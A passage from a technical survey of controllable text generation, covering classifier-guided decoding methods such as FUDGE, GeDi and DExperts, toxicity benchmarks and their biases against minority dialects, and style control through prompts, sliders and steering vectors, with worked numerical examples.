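|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.22 | 37.1 |
| Weighted decoding | 0.14 | 33.8 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.28 | 24.9 |
| PPLM, without reranking | 0.48 | 43.1 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 40.7 |

FUDGE's lead over PPLM on this count is modest (p = 0.04), but the gap was larger with human readers, who marked 74% of FUDGE's texts as on topic and 45% of PPLM's. They rated fluency at 4.16 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM. Yang and Klein left out PPLM's reranking to compare the steering alone. Reranking had added only about five points to PPLM's topic results, so it probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Dathathri and colleagues' conclusion about reweighting was therefore too broad, because reweighting can work very well with a classifier trained to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute.

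Doubling λ to 8 raised the count to 0.76 and the perplexity to 56.5. To save time, FUDGE scores only the 200 most likely tokens under the base model. Scoring 100 tokens instead lowered the count to 0.54, and scoring 400 raised it only to 0.61.

Yang and Klein's other experiments covered rhyming couplets and formality in translation from Spanish, but not sentiment. For couplets, FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases, a fine-tuned model in 21% and PPLM in none. In translation, FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48 without making the translations less accurate. A separate model that rewrote the finished translations raised the score to 0.97, but cut their match with reference translations by more than half.

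### The cost per token

Yang and Klein generated their 420 topic texts in 15 minutes with FUDGE, while PPLM took a few hours on the same hardware. FUDGE needs only the base model's output probabilities, so it avoids backward passes through a large network, and a user can replace the base model with any other that divides text into the same tokens.

Madotto and colleagues applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a chat model trained on Reddit, and report 148.5 seconds per token. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and Klein's timing, which works out to well under a second per token, and the older graphics card probably explains only part of the difference. Even the lower figure is slow for conversation. Madotto and colleagues therefore ran PPLM in advance, collected its replies, and trained small add-on modules called adapters to imitate them, one for each attribute. The adapters took 0.123 seconds per token.

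The adapters also controlled the replies better than PPLM itself. An independent classifier found the requested attribute in 70.0% of the adapters' replies and 49.5% of PPLM's. The classifier used for steering found it in 96.5% and 73.3%, so a method's own attribute model is a poor measure of its success. The vocabulary was also narrow. Negative replies relied on "horrible", "terrible" and "worst", and business replies on words such as "car" and "store", which are too general to make the topic clear.

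### What classifier guidance is for now

PPLM and FUDGE were developed when the only way to get cheerful text from GPT-2 was to intervene in its computation. Users of chat models can ask for it in the prompt. Lorandi and Belz include this approach in their 2026 comparison, giving Llama 2 prompts that name the sentiment or topic in one sentence. Recent work with guiding classifiers mostly concerns attributes that are harder to request in words.

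A classifier can also steer language difficulty. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) used FUDGE to keep Qwen2.5-72B at a level that beginners in Japanese could follow. The model is about 200 times the size of Dathathri and colleagues' GPT-2. For each of the 50 most likely next tokens, a classifier estimated how difficult the unfinished sentence would be with that token added. Learners understood 83.3% of replies with FUDGE, compared with 39.4% when a short prompt asked for simple language. A detailed prompt with sample vocabulary reached 58.3%, as did generating five replies and picking the easiest.

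The prompted model also drifted back towards near-native Japanese as a conversation went on. The classifier prevented this drift because it acts on every token. Learners rated FUDGE's replies almost as natural as the best alternative's (7.33 against 7.50 out of 10). The study had only six participants and 36 rated replies per method, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Newer models may also follow such prompts better. Jin and colleagues couldn't apply FUDGE to GPT-4 because FUDGE needs the model's full output distribution.

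Aperstein and colleagues generate headlines using two prefix classifiers. One rewards features that engage a reader, and the other penalises clickbait, which they treat as the same features taken too far. Adjusting the two weights makes a headline more neutral or more lively. In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues had steered towards clickbait, and full PPLM raised its share from 36.3% to 60.7%.

A program can guide generation in place of a trained classifier. Wang and colleagues list a code-generation method in which a program analyses the unfinished code and guides the choice of the next token. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) scores unfinished sentences with short Python programs, one for each grammar point, so it needs no labelled examples. It also extends many partial sentences in parallel and reweights them by score as they grow, whereas FUDGE extends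 only one.

PPLM's idea of following a classifier's gradient is better suited to diffusion models, which refine a whole passage from random noise over many steps. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) uses diffusion to plan a passage before a language model writes it. A small classifier trained on film and product reviews steers the plan, and the system balanced sentiment control and fluency better than DExperts, which fine-tunes whole language models as guides. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a version of classifier steering for models that write in blocks of tokens. It reweights a whole block at a time and treats the tokens within a block as independent to keep the calculation manageable.

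Like FUDGE, *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) steers generation based on what the text is predicted to become, but it makes the prediction from the model's own activations instead of applying a separate classifier to the text.

Chemistry has supplied the clearest account of how a prefix classifier can fail. Laabid and Garg (2026), in *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning*, work with a model that takes a target molecule and writes out, token by token, the ingredients that could produce it. A chemist may want a particular type of reaction. The program searches for the highest-scoring strings instead of drawing at random, so guidance that shifts the probabilities without changing the ranking has no effect. For a wanted token to overtake the model's favourite, the classifier must satisfy

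log [score(wanted) / score(favourite)] > (1/λ) · log [p(favourite) / p(wanted)]

where λ is the control strength. If the model gives its favourite 0.90 and the wanted token 0.05, the classifier has to score the wanted token more than 18 times as high at λ = 1, or about 4.2 times as high at λ = 2.

Estimating such a ratio reliably with ordinary training requires examples of the wanted reaction that continue with the model's most probable token. Laabid and Garg calculate that each prefix needs about ten such examples, and reaction databases contain far fewer. They add artificial examples with a random last token, and a training penalty that applies whenever the correct token does not outscore the model's most probable token by a set margin. With guidance by reaction type, the planner found complete routes for 78.4% of 190 test molecules, up from 16.8% without guidance. A classifier trained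 with this margin no longer strictly estimates a probability, so the method gives up the exact target of Bayes' rule to change the outcome of the search.

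## Toxicity: suppressing an unwanted attribute

Toxicity control aims for the absence of an attribute. A positive review has to express its sentiment somewhere, but a non-toxic text can have any subject and tone as long as it avoids insults, threats and slurs. Most text already does. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) found that about 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic. At that rate, conditioning exactly on "not toxic" gives a distribution with a KL divergence of only about 0.04 from the original, so in principle detoxification should hardly change a model.

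The remaining failures still matter. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large language model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application. When toxic text is rare, the attribute model's mistakes also matter more, because it has far more harmless texts to misjudge than toxic ones.

Most studies take their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring tool made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Whether a comment fits this definition depends on the reader as well as the text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there, which is hard to reconcile with the definition.

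Whether a word is toxic also depends on who says it. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that would be an attack from anyone else, but Perspective scores only the words. A language model belongs to no group, and Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, conclude that it generally shouldn't use reclaimed slurs, though they accept exceptions for some applications.

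### Measuring a rare failure

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the standard test, *RealToxicityPrompts*, from 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores each continuation from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as toxic. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation.

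On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. The much larger GPT-3 did no better, at 0.52 and 50%. Some of the innocent-looking prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended with an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of".

A toxicity probability of 48% means that 48% of prompts produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, not that about half the output was toxic. If every continuation had the same 4.2% chance of being toxic, that figure would be about 66%. The observed 48% is lower, which suggests that the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, although Jigsaw changed Perspective between the two measurements.

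Both measures also rise with the number of continuations sampled per prompt. If each has a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 40% with ten and 72% with 25. This affects the early comparison of methods by Gehman and colleagues. PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability, 17%, but they sampled only ten continuations per prompt from it because each took 14 seconds. With 25 per prompt, the figures were 23% for further training on non-toxic web text and 43% for blocking a list of offensive words.

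### PPLM's toxicity test

Dathathri and colleagues had already tried PPLM, which adjusts a model's activations with a classifier's gradient, on 13 prompts. Ten were adversarial triggers, odd strings of words that a search program had optimised to provoke racist text. The other three were single words, each naming an ethnic or religious group. Four volunteers labelled 50 passages per prompt, with and without PPLM.

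With the triggers, the share of toxic passages fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On the ordinary prompts, it fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". None of these three changes was statistically significant. In total, the number of toxic passages on ordinary prompts fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, which is compatible with a modest benefit or none. Reliably detecting a drop from 10% to 5% takes more than 400 passages before and 400 after. The evidence from the triggers is much stronger, but it applies to an attack rather than everyday use.

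### GeDi: Bayes' rule with two labels

An ordinary classifier has to run once for each possible next token, which means over 20,000 runs per step with a typical vocabulary. Krause and colleagues avoid this in GeDi by using a language model as the classifier. They train a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on texts that each begin with their label, so the model learns how both toxic and non-toxic text continue.

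At each step, GeDi runs this model twice, once with the wanted label c and once with the unwanted label c̄. The two runs give every token's probability under both labels, and Bayes' rule turns them into a score:

p(c | x₁…xₜ) = P(c) · p(x₁…xₜ | c) / [P(c) · p(x₁…xₜ | c) + P(c̄) · p(x₁…xₜ | c̄)]

Suppose the text so far is equally likely under both labels, and P(c) and P(c̄) are equal. A token with probability 0.02 under the non-toxic label and 0.08 under the toxic one gets a score of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2. A token with probability 0.05 under both gets 0.5. GeDi then reweights the base model's probabilities by these scores, with ω setting the control strength, and removes some of the lowest-scoring tokens. It also adjusts the scores for the length of the text, which Krause and colleagues found more robust.

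Comparing two labels cancels whatever the two sets of training texts have in common. Krause and colleagues showed this for sentiment with a small model trained on film reviews. When that model continued the openings of book chapters by itself with the positive label, readers thought 55–61% of the results resembled film reviews. The share fell to 2% when the model only guided GPT-2 XL, and the tone was more positive.

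Readers rated the toxicity of 100 samples per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). GPT-2 XL averaged 1.45, and GeDi with ordinary language-model training lowered this to 1.13. Adding a penalty for misclassified texts during training gave a toxicity score of 1.17 but improved the writing, which scored 3.44 out of 4, compared with 3.25 for ordinary training and 3.23 for GPT-2 XL. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 XL alone and 3.116 for PPLM.

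### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate models. The expert is a GPT-2 fine-tuned on non-toxic comments, and the anti-expert is one fine-tuned on toxic comments. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, expert and anti-expert, the next-token distribution is

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α is the control strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the base model's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescales.

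Take the prefix "The referee is" with three possible next words and α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used.

| Next word | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | z + 2(z⁺ − z⁻) | Base probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| late | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| stupid | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The expert and anti-expert give "late" the same score, so its logit doesn't change. The logit of "stupid" falls by 3, which divides its probability by about 20 before rescaling. The correction depends only on the two models' scores for the next word, whereas GeDi's score also includes evidence from the text so far. To keep the text fluent, DExperts first uses top-p sampling to keep only the base model's most likely tokens, so the small models can't introduce a word that is implausible under the base model.

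Liu and colleagues trained the pair on public comments labeled by humans. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators did (about 160,000 comments), and as non-toxic if none did (about 1.4 million). They tested GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection, but used only 1,000 for PPLM because it is slow.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
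|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small pair | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The expert alone was barely less toxic than GPT-2, so most of the benefit comes from subtracting the anti-expert. The expert still helps by cancelling the style of online comments, and perplexity rose from 32.4 to 52.0 without it. PPLM had almost no effect, although it did well in Gehman and colleagues' test. That test's ten-sample limit explains part of the difference, and Liu and colleagues also had to retrain PPLM's classifier for a larger model.

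Human judges saw a smaller improvement. In pairwise comparisons, they rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. Many pairs probably contained nothing toxic, since each pair had one sampled continuation per model instead of the worst of 25.

DExperts needs only the base model's output. It cut the toxicity probability of GPT-3 Ada from 51.5% to 11.1%, even though OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens. A pair trained for around three minutes on a sample with about 650 toxic comments matched GeDi. The same formula works for sentiment. With a pair trained on film reviews, 94.5% of continuations of neutral prompts were positive, compared with 50.0% for GPT-2. When the prompt was strongly negative, only 36.4% were positive.

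In later tests, Surana and colleagues reproduced the drop in toxicity, but generation took ten times as long. *UniDetox* (2025) found that DExperts' results varied considerably between base models.

### The cost to dialects and minority groups

The main objection to detoxification is that it makes models worse at handling harmless text by and about minorities. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied PPLM, GeDi and further training on non-toxic text to GPT-2 and measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. The uncontrolled model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English, and strong GeDi control raised this ratio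 to about 400.

Perplexity can exaggerate such a gap, because a few words with near-zero probability can dominate the score. But human readers also noticed a difference. Xu and colleagues gave the models 50 half-tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with GPT-2's. The detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style for prompts in African-American English. On topic, crowdworkers preferred GeDi to GPT-2 only half as often as they did for the other dialect.

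Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mark it as toxic, and many toxic comments mention the minority they attack. The attribute model learns to associate both the dialect and the identity words with toxicity, and then steers the text away from them. Raising the control strength makes this worse, because the method follows a faulty target more closely. Xu and colleagues didn't test DExperts, but Liu and colleagues trained it on the same Jigsaw collection, so it could easily have the same fault.

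Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text after removing the 78% of documents that scored above 0.05 for toxicity. The model trained on unfiltered text predicted text about actresses and actors equally well, while the filtered one did worse on text about actresses than on text about actors. Among the ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. These declines come from changing the training data, so they don't measure how much GeDi or DExperts worsens predictions.

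When Welbl and colleagues instead filtered finished samples, prediction loss rose by a similar small amount for every group. They warn that loss can rise only slightly even when a filter removes most texts about a group. If a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it raises the loss on an n-token text by at most ln(1/ε)/n per token. A filter that made texts about actresses 100 times rarer would add at most 0.046 per token to the loss on a 100-token passage, which looks negligible.

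Xu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the damage may come from a mismatch in genre, because the attribute models learned from comments and the test used tweets. The mismatch explains the general rise in perplexity better than it explains the gap between dialects, since the test sets for both dialects were tweets. Readers in Welbl and colleagues' study found that detoxification made little difference (at most 4%) to how grammatical or comprehensible the text was. But the prompts came from the general web, so minority dialects had little influence on the result.

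A third reply concerns the toxicity that remains after training on filtered data. Perspective still gave a higher toxicity probability for prompts in African-American English than in White-Aligned English (22% against 14%). Human raters found similar, very low levels of toxicity for both, so the gap seems to be mostly Perspective's error. Welbl and colleagues argue that less biased classifiers could reduce the trade-off. That is plausible, but Xu and colleagues considered the debiasing methods of 2021 far from perfect.

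### How far to trust a toxicity score

After detoxification, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags as toxic are false alarms. Welbl and colleagues' raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 from their most heavily filtered model.

Base rates explain much of this. Gehman and colleagues treat a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic. In such a collection, a text that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of being toxic. Where only 4% of texts are toxic, the same score implies a probability of about 27%. If detoxification reduces that share to 0.4%, the probability falls below 4%.

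Perspective's scores also change over time. When researchers rescored Gehman and colleagues' prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in a well-known benchmark. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to use it to rescore old outputs or add new methods to old comparisons. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed reference.

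Perspective is weakest on implicit hostility, such as a politely worded stereotype. Surana and colleagues report that 98.5% of DExperts' outputs were safe on prompts designed to elicit implicit hate, but they used Perspective to judge safety, so the true figure is probably lower. A method's training data and its grader can also share a bias. Liu and colleagues trained DExperts on human labels from a Jigsaw dataset, not on Perspective's labels as Hartmann and colleagues state. Perspective is also Jigsaw's, so both the method and its grader reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

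Newer classifiers can do better, depending on the test. *Optimus* (2025) reports an average F1 of 70% for Perspective, 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 90.3% for its own classifiers built from a safety-trained Llama 2. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) found that Perspective was no more accurate than guessing. *ToxiFrench* (2025) found that most models overestimated toxicity in French text. A method's toxicity score is therefore hard to interpret without the name and version of the classifier, and preferably a sample of human ratings.

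### Detoxifying models that already have safety training

Unlike most current chat models, GPT-2 had no safety training, and much recent research still uses models without it. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, chose such versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma because they produce toxic text more readily. Their method makes small random changes to the numerical representation of the prompt, measures how each affects the toxicity of the continuation, and shifts the representation in the direction that lowers it. The method usually achieved the best balance between low toxicity and fluency, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would help a safety-trained model.

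*DSCD* (2025) comes closer to the question by testing both a safety-trained Qwen2 and a Llama 2 with its safety training undone. One version of its decoding method improved detoxification by 11.78% on average. That average could come mainly from Llama 2, so it is weak evidence that the method helps the safety-trained Qwen2.

The likely benefit of suppressing toxicity during generation depends on how often the model still produces it. If a safety-trained model gives one toxic reply in 10,000, a method that prevents 90% of them stops nine in every 100,000 replies, but it adds computation to all 100,000 and may change many harmless ones. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) lists extra computation, reduced usefulness and poor transfer between models as common weaknesses of safety methods that act during generation. These methods are more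 promising against attacks, which raise the failure rate, and PPLM's clearest success was against adversarial triggers.

Some researchers now guide a model during generation to make up for safety training it lacks. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), a small model trained to resist harmful requests steers a larger one that shares its vocabulary, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the larger model. The method resembles DExperts but has a broader aim than avoiding rude language.

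## Style and intensity: instructions, control codes and steering vectors

Style attributes concern how a text expresses its content, and include formality, tone (such as humorous or serious), persona and the language of the output. Style requests often aim for an intermediate level of an attribute, such as a cover letter that is friendly without being familiar, whereas toxicity control tries to keep the attribute as close to zero as possible. Liang and colleagues distinguish explicit requests, such as a prompt for a Shakespearean tone, from implicit ones that nobody repeats each time, such as the requirement that a customer-service system sound positive.

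### A direction and an amount

Most style attributes come in degrees because they result from many small choices. A writer can remove one contraction or all of them, and put a joke in one paragraph or in every sentence. Even output language can be mixed, as when a reply begins in Arabic and switches to English. A control method therefore has to set an amount as well as a direction, and the instruction "more formal" specifies only the direction.

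*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures the two kinds of error separately. It uses fixed rules to score each text from 0 to 1 on formality, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and length, which makes the text a point in a four-dimensional space. A request to rewrite a text is an arrow from the original to a target. Miscalibration is the error along the arrow, divided by the arrow's length. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, is the error at right angles to the arrow, divided by the distance the text actually moved.

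Suppose a user wants to raise formality from 0.3 to 0.6 and keep reading difficulty at 0.5. The new text scores 0.5 for formality and 0.65 for difficulty. Formality falls 0.1 short of the requested increase of 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Orthogonality is the unwanted change in difficulty, 0.15, divided by the total distance moved, 0.25, which gives 0.6.

### Controls learned in training

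A model can learn style settings from labels in its training data. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained *CTRL* on 140 GB of text, with a control code at the start of each sequence to show where the text came from. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model p(x|c), the probability of a text x given a code c. No separate attribute model is needed, because the code is part of the prefix. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a scene with screaming and a spider's tears under the Horror code, and a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 under the Reviews code.

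The codes come from labels that the text already had, such as its website or Reddit forum. One of them, Reviews, comes in degrees. A rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case. Formality has no such code, because web pages don't come with formality ratings. A code also carries over whatever else its source texts share, so Horror changes the subject as well as the tone. Users can combine codes to some extent. A diet forum's code with a translation template produced alternating English and German sentences about losing weight. But a new code requires more training, and the original training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores.

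Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, train a control with far fewer parameters than fine-tuning the whole model. They leave the model's weights unchanged and learn a short prefix for each task. The prefix adds about ten positions before the prompt, with stored keys and values that don't correspond to real words. Training adjusts these keys and values until the model gives the training examples a high probability. PPLM also changes stored keys and values, but it has to recalculate the change at every token.

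A prefix trained to write text from tables has about 250,000 parameters, roughly 0.1% of the model's size, so a company could store a separate one for each user. Prefixes matched full fine-tuning on that task but did somewhat worse on summarisation, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 for overlap with reference summaries. Neither task is about style, so these results are only indirect evidence that prefixes would control it well. The method also has no setting for strength, so the user gets the intensity of the training examples.

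### Asking in words

Li and Liang trained prefixes partly because written instructions didn't work on most models of the time. In their early trials, GPT-2 and BART failed to follow instructions such as "summarize the following table in one sentence", and only GPT-3 succeeded. A model that has learned only to continue web text may well treat an instruction as the start of a page of instructions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with suitable replies, which makes a reply the likely continuation. An instruction then works like a control code, except that the user can write any phrase, even one that wasn't in the training data.

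Words usually convey the direction of a change better than its size. Chang and colleagues gave models 2,048 rewriting requests, each to change three of the four attributes. The prompts used "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5, as in "make this slightly more formal". Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Some of this error comes from the wording, since the prompts did not define "slightly" as less than 0.2.

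Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the side effects. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of the Llama models, at 0.718, meaning the unrequested change was about as large as the change in the requested direction. Rewording the prompt made little difference, even with an explicit instruction to change nothing else. Generating many versions and keeping the closest one helped, but took a lot of compute. Fine-tuning a model to reduce the error in formality and reading difficulty did about as well as picking the best of 128 versions, but side effects remained.

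These results probably overstate the problem for everyday use. The test gives unusual combinations, such as "more formal but shorter", as much weight as common ones, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Turning a phrase into a slider

If a phrase sets the direction, a number can set the amount. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, let users attach a slider to any phrase in a prompt, such as "funny". At each step, their program compares the model's probabilities with and without the phrase:

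log p_λ(token) = log p(token | without phrase) + λ · [log p(token | with phrase) − log p(token | without phrase)]

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, λ = 1 is the same as an ordinary prompt, and higher values exaggerate the phrase's effect. If "funny" raises a word's probability from 0.01 to 0.03, then λ = 2 multiplies the original probability by nine before rescaling. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two probabilities shows how much the token raises the chance that the text has the attribute. So λ does the same job as ω in GeDi, and the language model serves as its own attribute model. The drawback is that each slider requires another run of the model at every token.

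Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested intensity control by generating text for 100 writing prompts at levels from 1 to 7. They compared their method with written settings such as "formality: 2/7", and GPT-5-mini rated the intensity of each result on the same scale. Under perfect control, the rating would rise by one point per level, a slope of 1. It rose by 0.61 points per level with their method and by 0.32 with written settings. The average distance from the ideal slope was 0.40 for their method and 0.69 for written settings.

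Agreement between GPT-5-mini and human raters was only moderate on a sample of 126 texts (κ = 0.410, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The slope also depends on how much of the λ range the seven levels cover. The test covered values from −10 to 10, but the effect levelled off at about 3.3, so the finished slider runs only from 0 to 3 and could have a different slope.

The system has other controls for attributes that don't come in degrees. Toggles turn a requirement on or off, dropdown menus offer alternatives such as different audiences, and steppers set counts such as the number of paragraphs. In one study, 12 participants created 530 controls, of which 52% were sliders, 25% toggles, 17% dropdowns and 6% steppers. They used sliders mostly for tone, and toggles mostly to include or leave out content. Sliders also accounted for about 86% of later adjustments, which suggests that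 people had to see a draft before they knew how strong a tone they wanted.

Participants also tried to reproduce target texts that each had four required preferences, such as a formal tone and a manager as the reader. They met an average of 3.61 of the four with the controls and 3.31 with an ordinary chat interface running the same model (p = 0.036). The system also suggested preferences, highlighted the words that each control had affected and kept a map of earlier drafts, so the sliders may account for only part of the difference.

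### How a steering vector works

A steering vector also has an adjustable strength, but it changes the model's activations instead of its output probabilities. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. To make a formality vector, a researcher runs the model on formal and informal texts, averages the activations h at a chosen layer for each group, and subtracts:

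v = average of h over formal texts − average of h over informal texts

The subtraction removes what the two groups have in common, such as English grammar. The researcher then scales v to length 1 and adds it during generation, with a strength α:

h ← h + αv

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the formal average is (4, 1) and the informal average is (1, 5), the difference is (3, −4), and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, −0.8). Multiplying this vector by α = 5 and adding it to an activation of (2, 2) gives (5, −2). A negative α would push the text towards informality.

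With α = 100, the same activation becomes (62, −78). A very different activation, (−3, 4), becomes (57, −76), which points in almost the same direction. The added vector is so large that it obscures most of what distinguished the two, including information about the user's question. A moderate α can therefore change the style of an answer, while a very large one tends to produce text that doesn't answer the question.

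How large α can be before it is too large depends on the model, because activations differ in size. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, report a median activation length of about 6 for Mistral-7B and between 200 and 310 for two Gemma 2 models. They searched for the best strength between 0.1 and 0.25 for Mistral-7B and between 4 and 16 for the Gemma 2 models.

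### AxBench: vectors against prompts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. The vector methods learned each concept from 72 examples that a language model wrote to contain it and 72 examples without it. Two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models then answered ten everyday instructions for each concept, with each method used to bring the concept into the replies. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept on five instructions and tested it on the other five. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

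A judge model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

| Method | 2-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
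| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and produce the concept) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894 and steering with the difference of averages scored 0.239. The larger model followed prompts much better but was no easier to steer with a simple vector. The gap could therefore be even wider for today's largest models, though AxBench didn't test any.

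A vector that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering a model to produce it. Wu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the activations, which scored 0.940 at detecting concepts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its direction scored only 0.098 when used as a steering vector. A vector trained only to make the model write the example replies did even worse at steering, scoring 0.026. ReFT-r1 trains one vector to both detect and produce the concept, which Wu and colleagues suggest may be the key to better steering.

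In the same experiment, every method's replies became less relevant to the instruction as the strength α increased. The concept score rose and then fell in earlier layers, but mostly kept rising in later ones. A large α in later layers can therefore fill a reply with the concept while making the answer worse.

The autoencoder result has since proved too pessimistic. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each one represents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching them with the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and tuned each one's strength separately. On several of the site's forums, the selected features scored about as well as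 LoRA had in AxBench.

Steering vectors still did worse than prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because the concepts were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is hard to beat because models are trained to respond to prompts. They call steering a form of "controlled" damage to the model.

### Output language and variable strength

Gurgurov and colleagues report results more favourable to vectors. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each attribute, they computed the difference at every layer between the average activations for 900 texts with the attribute and 900 without it. For German, the texts without the attribute were a mix of the eight other languages, so that the vector would represent German and not merely "anything but English".

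The models answered 90 questions written in nine languages. The prompting method added a short request such as "Respond in German." Scores, out of 100, are again the harmonic mean of success at the attribute and relevance to the question. A language identification program checked the output language, and a language model judged the styles.

| Attribute | Prompt | Vector, fixed strength | Vector, gated strength |
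|---|---|---|---|
| German | 96.6 | 94.7 | 97.1 |
| Spanish | 99.1 | 95.1 | 97.9 |
| Russian | 96.0 | 80.2 | 97.1 |
| Japanese | 94.8 | 72.2 | 92.2 |
| Arabic | 93.0 | 64.1 | 86.1 |
| English | 88.7 | 92.1 | 85.7 |
| Average of all nine languages | 94.7 | 82.5 | 93.1 |
| Formal | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Informal | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |
| Humorous | 83.9 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Serious | 98.2 | 96.5 | 97.6 |

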